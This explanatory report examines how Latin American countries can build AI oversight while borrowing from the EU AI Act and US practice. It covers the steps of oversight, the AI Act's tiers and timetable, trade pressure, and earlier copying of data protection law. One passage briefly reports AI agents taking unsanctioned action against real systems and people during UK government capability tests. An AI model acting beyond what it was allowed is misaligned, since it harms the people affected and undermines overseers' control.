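# Building AI oversight capacity in Latin America under imported regulatory models

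## What AI oversight requires, and what the EU and US models ask for

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system does, judging it against rules, and being able to make its developer or user change it. A state's oversight capacity consists of the legal powers, staff, money, technical skill and access to systems that it needs for this work. Most AI laws distinguish between providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their own work, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants. Latin America has many deployers, including hospitals, courts, banks and ministries, but almost all providers of the most capable models, which researchers call frontier models, are in the United States and China.

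In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no frontier developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers. They include Brazil and Chile in this group and write that each member must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

Legislators in the region also take much of their text from abroad. New Latin American proposals draw increasingly on the EU's AI Act, according to *The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026). The Act serves as a regulatory template, a foreign law that a country uses as the starting text or structure for its own. Its influence is an example of the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The lighter US approach is the rival template. A legislature can translate and amend a foreign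 statute in a year or two, but it probably takes longer to hire people who can test a credit-scoring model and to get a company in San Francisco to let them. Countries in the region may therefore have a law before they are able to apply it, which raises the question of what oversight is possible in the meantime.

### Five steps of oversight

A regulator who wants to change how an AI system behaves has to get through roughly five steps.

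1. Knowing that the system exists. A hospital can buy a triage tool, or a city can install face recognition, without any regulator hearing of it. Somebody has to keep a register, and the law has to oblige providers or deployers to enter their systems in it.
2. Getting information. The authority needs a legal power to demand documents, a penalty for refusals and false answers, and staff who can tell a useful technical file from a padded one.
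3. Testing. Documents record what the provider believes, or would like others to believe. Checking them takes access to the running system (for some questions, to the model inside it), test data that resemble local conditions, and people who know how to build a test. An AI audit, a structured examination of a system, its results or its documents against stated criteria, can cover this step or only the one before it.
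4. Ordering a change. The authority must be able to require a correction, restrict the system or take it off the market. It also needs something to hold over the company, such as local assets or a market worth keeping, and a court that will uphold the order.
5. Learning of incidents. Some harm shows up only in use. Companies need a duty to report it and a definition of what counts, and the state needs a desk that receives the reports and can connect one with another.

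A statute can create the powers on this list but not the staff or skill to use them, and the shortage is most serious in testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The British government learned of these events from its own tests, while governments without such a body had to wait for the publication.

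### How the EU AI Act works

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI by risk, with duties that grow with the harm a use of AI could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, sorts AI systems into four levels. The first covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build face recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in infrastructure or in products such as surgical robots. Systems in the third level have only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. Most AI falls into the fourth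 level, which carries almost no duties.

Providers of high-risk systems have most of the obligations. Before selling a system, they must run a risk management process, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also enter many of these systems in an EU database. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs. Public authorities, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

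The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this check itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, outside assessment applies to biometric systems in certain circumstances and to products whose own safety law already requires it. The outside assessors are "notified bodies", private or public laboratories and certifiers that a national authority has vetted. A country that copies this part of the Act therefore adopts self-assessment for the uses most likely to affect its citizens. Public checks happen after sale, if the country has an authority to carry them out.

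Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which vets the assessors, and at least one market surveillance authority, which does the usual supervisory work of monitoring compliance, investigating and imposing sanctions. Governments may give these jobs to new or existing bodies. Cyprus gave everything to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among fifteen existing bodies. Whatever the arrangement, the European Commission's *Article 70*, the official text of the clause on national authorities, requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Governments must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

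#### General-purpose models

Sorting AI by use does not work for a model that can write code, summarise medical notes and draft a contract. The Act calls this a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Schwab and colleagues use an example to explain why these models have separate rules. Whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which its developer chooses before anyone deploys it. Every product built on the model inherits those choices.

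All providers of such models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's capabilities or wide reach. The Act presumes that risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are individual calculations by a computer. The provider must then notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A compute threshold is useful because the developer can count operations before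 anyone has tested the model, but the count is a rough measure of what the model can do.

The Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office, with no role for national authorities. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

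The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies should meet the duties. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for models with systemic risk only. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to writing a risk framework, testing their models against it before release, and reporting the results to the AI Office. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a technical standard, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that only a harmonised standard (one that the EU has formally adopted) gives a company the legal presumption that it complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards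 bodies to write one for general-purpose models. The most detailed description in EU law of how to oversee a frontier model is therefore in a code that companies can decline to sign, although the underlying duties bind them either way.

#### The AI Office after the Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, the amendment moved more supervision from the member states to Brussels. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This includes most well-known chatbots. The Office also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure,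 policing, justice and much of finance.

The Omnibus spells out the Office's powers over these systems in unusual detail, and they closely match the steps of oversight. The Office can seek information through a simple request, which a company may ignore but may not answer falsely, or through a binding formal decision. To test a system, it can order access and explanations, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help. When it finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a set period, fine it, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the reports on to the member state concerned.

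The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, but inspectors may enter only business premises "located in the Union". For a company whose engineers and servers are in California, the EU relies on document requests, access orders and the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. Most Latin American countries that borrowed these clauses would have much less leverage, because their markets are smaller than the EU's.

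#### The timetable

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The dates now run as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission can fine general-purpose model providers |
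| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of synthetic content by older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Full compliance for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
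| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the rules applied |

The exemption in the last row is generous. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply may keep selling the same model with no new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date even if their design does not change.

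The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines of April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Standards are voluntary, but they contain much of the law's practical content. The European Commission says they help companies understand what they must do and help authorities know what to check.

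### The US approach as other countries receive it

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and the Trump administration opposes one. Other governments import a loose set of practices and documents from the United States instead. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards, published in January 2023. It organises an institution's work under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where a system is used and whom it affects), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). Using it is voluntary. An organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, does not have to submit paperwork to a regulator, and faces no penalty for applying the framework badly. Another country can adopt the framework quickly and gain a decent vocabulary for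 risk, but doing so gives its government no new power over anyone.

Binding federal rules come from agencies that already police a sector or a kind of conduct, so coverage depends on how far their existing mandates extend. The Food and Drug Administration covers medical devices, the Federal Trade Commission covers deceptive business practices, and financial regulators cover lending. Kulothungan and Gupta (2025) use self-driving cars as their case in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*. In their account, company-led safety certification replaces central approval, which speeds up deployment, and no federal rule requires companies to explain how their software decides in a crash. They also link the voluntary approach to documented cases of algorithmic bias and privacy problems. Their comparison is brief and broad, and it can't show that a stricter regime would have prevented those cases.

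Some states go further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and large developers must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for large developers, so the law relies mainly on publicity.

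The duties in California's SB 53 depend on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which have no direct equivalent in the EU regime, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues summarise. The comparison also found that incident reporting lacks a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, a duty to report near misses, and a way to raise an alarm because a harm would be irreversible. A country that copied either SB 53 or the EU Act unchanged would probably inherit those gaps.

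The federal government has meanwhile turned against state laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. He concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how companies and agencies deploy AI, which they can influence. Schwab and colleagues reply that testing this view requires first knowing what these countries have enacted. That is a fair point, but it does not refute his argument.

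### What each model takes for granted

The EU Act assumes that many supporting institutions already exist. The EU had product safety law, with laboratories and certifiers, long before it had an AI law, and the AI rules for products build on that system. Where assessors for AI are still missing, the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under other product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 2026. The Act also assumes that there are standards bodies that can turn a phrase like "adequate accuracy" into something measurable, and authorities whose staff can read a technical file and dispute it.

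Europe itself did not have all of this ready. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had named both, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither. Naming an authority is also the easier step, and a named authority may still lack the staff that Article 70 requires. All 27 had identified the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Many of these already existed, which suggests that a state can extend an old mandate much faster than it can set up a new function. Saverino and colleagues judge the Act too complex and resource-intensive to serve as a universal template, and the European record so far supports that judgment. The EU's difficulties may be temporary, and it could change its own deadlines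 when it fell behind. A country that copied the original deadlines, or duties that depend on European standards, has to notice the change and amend its own law.

The US model requires fewer new institutions because it relies on existing courts and enforcement agencies. A voluntary framework can do some good where a company that ignores it risks a lawsuit or action by a federal agency or state attorney general. These threats work best against domestic developers, whose offices and executives are within a court's reach. California's SB 53 is the clearest case, because several of the leading frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. The same law would be much harder to enforce in a country where these companies have only a sales office, or no office.

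Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they mapped outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several have set up bodies to study the models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on its findings.

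## How foreign rules reach Latin American law

Latin American users may benefit from European rules even where their own governments have done nothing. If a developer changes its model to satisfy the European Commission and then sells the same model in Peru, the EU has in effect regulated a product there. Foreign rules also arrive more deliberately, when legislators copy foreign texts, exporters want to sell in Europe, international organisations promote principles, or the United States attaches conditions to trade.

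People tend to call most of this influence the Brussels Effect. Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that the phrase has come to cover four different things, including EU law that applies directly to companies abroad. The distinctions matter because companies can follow EU rules in a country whose legislature has ignored them, and a legislature can copy the rules before any company follows them.

### Companies that apply one standard everywhere

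The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea of the Brussels Effect to explain why companies often follow EU rules even where they could legally do less. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists her five conditions:

1. The EU market is large enough that companies want to sell in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to write its rules and impose them.
3. The rules are strict, so a company that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
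4. The target is inelastic, meaning that stricter rules do not much change demand for the product.
5. The product is non-divisible, because making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is impractical or too expensive.

Companies that have already paid to comply with one government's rules may lobby other governments to adopt similar ones, which would impose the same costs on their local competitors.

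AI meets these conditions unevenly. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) counts 450 million consumers in the EU, so the market is large enough. The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The Commission has hired technical and legal experts for its AI Office, but Schwab and colleagues report a warning that the Office has too few resources for its mandate and that companies may end up leading the implementation of the Code of Practice. On strictness, Almada and Anca Radu have argued that the EU has only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so other countries may adopt stricter rules than the AI Act. A company that complied with the Act could then still break a Brazilian law.

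European users will not move abroad to get a chatbot, but a company that dislikes a European rule can keep its product out of Europe. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI providers by the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that the Act could lead some companies to delay features, or possibly whole products, for European customers. If a feature never launches in Europe, users elsewhere get no European safeguards with it.

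EU law's influence is visible when a company cites it as the reason for changing a product in countries without the same rule. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it began marking Claude's output "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide" to meet the EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The company describes the text watermark as imperceptible, and it seems to work by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. Software may miss it in short or heavily rewritten passages. Anthropic is also extending it to models released before 2 August 2026, when the duty began. Claude users in Colombia therefore get watermarked text whether or not Colombian law requires it.

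Lawyers at Slaughter and May suggest that this decision may have had more to do with computing costs than with European influence, since running a separate version of a model for each region takes a lot of computing power. That explanation fits Bradford's theory, which requires a product to be too expensive to split. The example still calls for caution because it involves one company and one duty, which concerns labelling rather than safety.

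*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that the effect was particularly likely among large US technology companies with systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

### Whether the model changes or only the paperwork

The main argument against a Brussels Effect for AI is that compliance is divisible, so a company can meet EU rules in Europe without applying them elsewhere. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, made this argument in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues summarise it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forced companies to rebuild the systems with which they collect, store and process personal data, and after that they had no economic reason to run a weaker system for the rest of the world.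 With AI, the expensive part is the trained model, which can stay the same in every market while the risk assessments and disclosures around it differ. A provider can give a bank in Frankfurt a full technical file and a bank in Asunción the minimum, at almost no extra cost.

This fits the duties to document and disclose very well. It fits the high-risk duties on data quality and accuracy less well because they concern the system itself, although a software company can switch some features, such as logging, on or off by country. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may mean changing the model. He thinks EU requirements could shape practice for these models only if the EU specifies them early enough.

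M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety programme, makes a general argument from that exception. In her account, which Schwab and colleagues also report, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

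The Code partly supports this reply. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures that signatories can take across a model's life, from filtering the training data to releasing the model in stages. Only some of these would automatically reach a user in Bolivia.

| Measure under the Code | Would it reach Bolivia? |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Yes, because the company trains one model on the filtered data |
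| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | Yes, because a stolen copy could do harm anywhere |
| Staging access to a new model | Only if the company uses the same stages in every country |
| Sending a safety report on the model to the AI Office | No, the report goes to Brussels |
| Reporting serious incidents | No, the reports go to the AI Office and European national authorities |

Users abroad may therefore get much of the safety work, while their regulators get almost none of the information it produces, which seriously limits the benefit for a government trying to build oversight capacity. The benefit also depends on which developers sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer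 is on the list.

Regulators could also use safety paperwork from other countries if it were easy to reuse. Christoph proposes that every safety report contain a standard summary of which version of the model evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in another country could then read the summary and decide whether it needed tests of its own. He thinks this would matter most to countries that import AI. He urged the AI Office to publish such a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, because companies would otherwise prepare different documents for each jurisdiction, and he has warned that these become hard to unify once companies are used to them.

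### Legislators who copy a text

Legislators and ministry officials can also borrow a foreign law without any company's involvement. Borrowing saves drafting time, and association with the EU lends a bill some authority. *AI Governance in Latin America*, Pomares's comparison of eight countries, reports that congresses in the region have become more fragmented and volatile, and that legislators in several countries debate AI bills that the executive neither started nor supports. A legislator without a ministry's drafters has good reason to start from a finished text.

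A similar structure is weak evidence that one law copied another, since any law that gets stricter as risk rises will have tiers. A drafter's own account is stronger evidence, as are clauses that make sense only alongside European institutions. Pomares finds EU influence in many of the region's proposals, including the Chilean government's bill of May 2024 and Brazil's PL 2338/2023, but she also finds adaptation to local needs, most clearly in the Brazilian debates. Peru passed a short AI law in 2023, before the EU adopted its own in 2024, so the original Peruvian text could have followed only drafts of the EU law.

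The AI Act is also difficult to borrow. Almada expects many countries to lack the technical and legal expertise to implement the parts on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, even if they want them. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites the scholar Ugo Pagallo, who thinks the Act combines product-safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers struggle to follow. But Bologa also thinks a prominent AI failure could change the politics quickly, and a government under pressure to act might adopt the text that already exists.

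### Access to the EU market

Market access was a strong reason to imitate European data protection law, because the EU can grant a country an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow there freely. The AI Act has no equivalent reward for governments. Its duties fall on individual providers, including foreign ones that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there. A Uruguayan company that exports a hiring tool to Spain would have to comply with the Act even if Uruguay had copied it into national law. The Act lets the EU authorise assessors from a country it has an agreement with, which could make exporting easier, but this depends more on negotiating a treaty than on copying the Act.

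Exporters can find it hard to tell whether the Act covers them. For example, the law firm Slaughter and May says that a single piece of AI-generated content made outside Europe could bring the original provider within the Act if it is shared on social media in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own, but the firm finds it unclear how a provider would prove that a use was of this kind. Some non-EU providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. These costs would be a far heavier burden for a small software company in Medellín than for Google.

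Bradford's theory predicts that exporters in this position will ask their own governments for matching rules. Such lobbying would be the clearest sign that market access was shaping AI bills in the region. Pomares instead reports that private companies have strongly resisted the European approach, often arguing that it would hinder innovation. The EU can still offer governments help instead of market access, for instance by training foreign regulators or supporting local institutions, and Almada counts this among the ways its rules spread.

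### Principles from international organisations

The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe supply principles and definitions, which governments adopt because doing so takes little effort and shows good intentions. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, includes Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. The AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, as Almada points out, so a Latin American bill with that definition may have taken it from the OECD rather than the EU. Treating all shared wording as EU influence therefore overstates that influence.

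UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, and UNESCO then produced a method for assessing whether a country is ready to implement it. The Inter-American Development Bank and CAF, the region's development bank, have also worked with governments on AI policy. CAF and UNESCO supported the ministerial meetings that led to a regional declaration in Montevideo in 2024. The influence of these bodies should show up in national strategies, but those strategies have a poor record. Pomares describes the first round, from 2018 to 2021, as largely aspirational in several countries. Mexico and Argentina finished their strategies shortly before a change of government, and neither came into force.

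The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states among the negotiators, five of them Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Brazil and Chile, whose general AI bills are most often compared with the EU's, did not take part. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, but officials who spent two years negotiating its definitions probably use some of them in their work at home.

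### US trade pressure

The US government mostly wants foreign governments to refrain from certain rules, so if it succeeds, those rules would be missing from their laws. The best text to study is Argentina's agreement with the United States, signed on 5 February 2026 according to *US–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026), a note by the Argentine law firm Marval. Washington had announced the outline of this deal in November 2025, along with similar ones for Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala that also contained promises on digital trade.

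The three articles on digital trade in the *Argentina – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026) do not mention AI. In them, Argentina promises not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies or adopt measures that discriminate against US digital services. It also promises not to require US companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. According to Marval's *What Does the Argentina–US Agreement Entail for IT Matters?*, Argentina agreed in the annexes to give certainty that companies can transfer personal data to the United States.

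Argentina's source-code promise matters most for AI oversight. A regulator or court can still order a company to preserve its code, or an algorithm expressed in it, and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. The promise does not cover government procurement, so a ministry that buys an AI system could ask for the code in the contract. Argentina has probably given up the power to impose a general duty to submit code before sale. A company might try to stretch "other proprietary knowledge" to cover routine technical files, which would be a more serious obstacle to an EU-style law. A rule for only the largest models would fall mainly on US and Chinese companies, and US negotiators could call it discriminatory even if it never mentioned nationality.

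The part of the agreement that affects AI most directly concerns medical devices. Argentina must accept clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that a medical device made in the United States meets Argentina's requirements for sale. Many such devices now contain AI. Requiring a separate Argentine conformity assessment for an AI diagnostic device that the US agency had already cleared would seem to break that promise. These concessions also give Argentina little security, because the United States remains free to impose additional tariffs, for example over what it considers unfair trade practices.

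With Brazil, the United States has used an investigation instead of an agreement. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the government to impose tariffs on countries whose practices it judges unfair to US commerce. In July 2025, the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 case against Brazil covering digital trade and electronic payments, preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and deforestation. The digital complaints concern social media platforms' liability for users' posts, limits on sending personal data abroad, and Pix, the central bank's payment system. AI regulation is not a listed subject, but an AI law that placed duties on US companies would be close to the subjects of the digital complaints.

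The available evidence does not show that trade pressure changed any AI bill in Latin America. It includes no case of legislators dropping a clause and giving a tariff threat or trade promise as the reason. Argentina had little to give up, since its legislators had not agreed on whether they wanted a general AI law, according to Pomares and colleagues. In Brazil, industry opposition had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions by the time the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, months before the Section 301 case began. The bill was still in committee at the end of July 2026. US pressure may have contributed to that delay, but the bill was moving slowly before the pressure started. Trade threats could also persuade a government not to propose a bill, which would leave no text to compare.

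### How far the AI Act has spread

Observers disagree about how much of the AI Act has reached Latin America, partly because they measure different things. *Artificial intelligence* (Deslandes, 2026), published by the International Bar Association, gives the most confident account. Deslandes interviewed officers of the association's Latin American forum. One of them, the Chilean lawyer Jose Luis Ambrosy, says the region is adopting a broad, risk-based framework "inspired by Europe, with a focus on fundamental rights". Another, Patricia Silberman, says the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules are closer to the EU's than to those of the United States. Their evidence is the design of laws and bills, such as Peru's classification of AI in hiring and dismissal as high-risk.

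Practitioners told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, almost the opposite a year earlier, according to *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (Andrews, 2025). Hundreds of bills were under discussion, but only Peru had passed a law. The panel, which included lawyers from Chile and Argentina, doubted that regulators in many countries could handle the EU AI Act's layers of enforcement. Mariano Peruzzotti, from Argentina, argued that the EU can impose strict rules because of its market, while Latin American governments can't risk driving away investors. Javeria Sepulveda, from Chile, said that in countries where citizens distrust the state, a promise that the government will monitor AI may not reassure them.

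These two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Sepulveda recommended that governments take risk-based classification, human rights protections and transparency from the EU approach and adapt them to local conditions. Ambrosy would count a law built that way as following the EU model. The panel was asking whether the whole Act, with its institutions, would become established, and Deslandes' interviewees are not very hopeful about that either. One of them, Andrea Saffie, warns that the Act's extensive obligations can strain regulators with limited resources and push innovation into the informal economy.

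Bologa's study for CEPA used a third measure, the number of countries worldwide with similar frameworks. She found only a few. Peru had passed a law, and Canada and Brazil were drafting theirs. She described both drafts as stuck and doubted that Peru had the oversight to make its law work. Her count leaves out Chile's bill, which Pomares regards as inspired by the Act, so it is probably a little low for Latin America. Still, three or four countries is a small number compared with the governments around the world that modelled data protection laws on the GDPR.

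The strongest objection to EU influence comes from Bhatti (2026), *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. Bhatti calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and wants developing countries to reject them in favour of flexible, regional arrangements. She makes a fair complaint that these countries adopt rules they had no part in writing. But most of her evidence of harm concerns data protection, and much of it comes from Europe and Africa. On AI she finds only two "replications" in Latin America, in Brazil and Peru, which is weak support for a charge of imperialism in AI regulation. Her point about limited state capacity is stronger, and people who favour regulation make it too.

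Academic assessments fall between these positions. Almada expects the AI Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR because it faces more competition as a template. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), a peer-reviewed article, concludes that the Act's external impact looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try out their own versions of shared goals and learn from one another's results. That seems a reasonable description of the bills, though such learning requires somebody to apply the rules and produce results.

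Schwab and colleagues counted provisions that bear on general-purpose AI and found eighteen binding ones in Brazil, more than in any other jurisdiction in their sample except the EU. All eighteen are in three instruments already in force, which concern criminal law, the courts and elections, and none comes from PL 2338/2023. Peru's binding provisions are all prohibitions in a criminal statute. Chile had one bill in committee and no binding provisions.

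## What happened when the region adopted European data protection law

Latin American legislators have borrowed from European data protection law for more than 25 years. Such laws give people rights over their personal information and put duties on the companies and public bodies that hold it. In the European model, a specialised public authority enforces them, much as the AI Act expects supervisory authorities to enforce its rules. The region's record is therefore good evidence of what happens when a country adopts a law that depends on a regulator it has not yet built.

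### Laws that followed the 1995 directive

The EU's first general data protection law, a 1995 directive, set out what each member state's own law had to contain. Saverino and colleagues list nine Latin American countries that later passed comprehensive laws: Chile in 1999, Argentina and Paraguay in 2000, Uruguay in 2008, Mexico in 2010, Costa Rica and Peru in 2011, and Colombia and Nicaragua in 2012.

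These countries already had some tradition of data protection. Dictatorships had kept secret files on citizens, and several South American constitutions afterwards included habeas data, a person's right to see, correct and update the information held about them. Brazil's 1988 constitution was the first to do so.

Chile's case shows that a law passed after the directive was not necessarily influenced by it. Chile's law came four years after the directive, but Saverino and colleagues report that the directive played no discernible part in the debates. The text derived from a 1992 Spanish law that had created a data protection agency, but Chile left the agency out. Chileans whose personal data a company misused had to take the company to court themselves, and 27 years after the law passed they still have no specialised authority to turn to.

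Spain later did much to spread the European model. It runs the permanent secretariat of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which regulators formed in 2003. In 2017 the network approved common standards that cite the GDPR as a benchmark, with support from the European Commission. Legislators in the region who wanted a European text could therefore get one in Spanish, along with advice from officials who had applied similar rules. AI law has no equivalent network of comparable age.

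### Laws that followed the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and three months later Brazil passed its General Data Protection Law (LGPD). Uruguay amended its data protection law the same year to add elements of the GDPR. Ecuador passed its first general law in 2021, and Chile rewrote its 1999 law through Law 21.719, published in December 2024. The legal scholars Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert call this pattern "GDPR mimesis," in which lawmakers who want to regulate a digital technology feel bound to reproduce the GDPR's structure and institutions.

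The LGPD closely copies the GDPR in most respects. In its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, found that the two laws define personal data and sensitive data in much the same way, share the same principles, and have a very similar territorial reach. Both also provide for data protection officers, records of processing, and impact assessments, which are written studies of how a use of data could harm people. The laws differ more in companies' obligations and the consequences of not meeting them.

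| Subject | GDPR | Brazil's LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Compulsory when the risk to people is likely to be high | The authority may ask for one, and its guidance recommends one for high-risk uses |
| Fully automated decisions | People can demand that a human intervene | People can demand a review, which another machine may carry out |
| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement |
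| Police and state security | A separate EU directive covers the police | Largely exempt, with no separate law |

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a natural person review an automated decision. The government removed that requirement by provisional measure in December 2018. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. Brazil's law also has a weaker duty to conduct impact assessments than the GDPR. An AI regulator would want both human review and a strong assessment duty, so the parts of the GDPR most useful for AI oversight were among those that Brazil weakened.

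Companies can also withhold some information to protect commercial and industrial secrets. This concerned the EDPB, which asked the European Commission to monitor the effect on people's right to information and on the powers of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD. The board also noted that Brazil's Supreme Court has extended some of the LGPD's protections to criminal investigations, even though the law exempts them.

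Chile and Ecuador adapted the fines as well. Chile's highest ordinary fine is 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million, although large companies that offend repeatedly can be fined up to 4% of annual revenue. Ecuador's maximum is 1% of turnover. These fines could hurt a local clinic or retailer, but a multinational technology company could treat the ordinary fines as a running cost.

### Adequacy as a reward

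An adequacy decision lets a hospital in Madrid use a data processor in São Paulo without further authorisation. Otherwise, they need another legal instrument, such as standard contractual clauses, which is less stable and makes transactions more complicated, according to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*.

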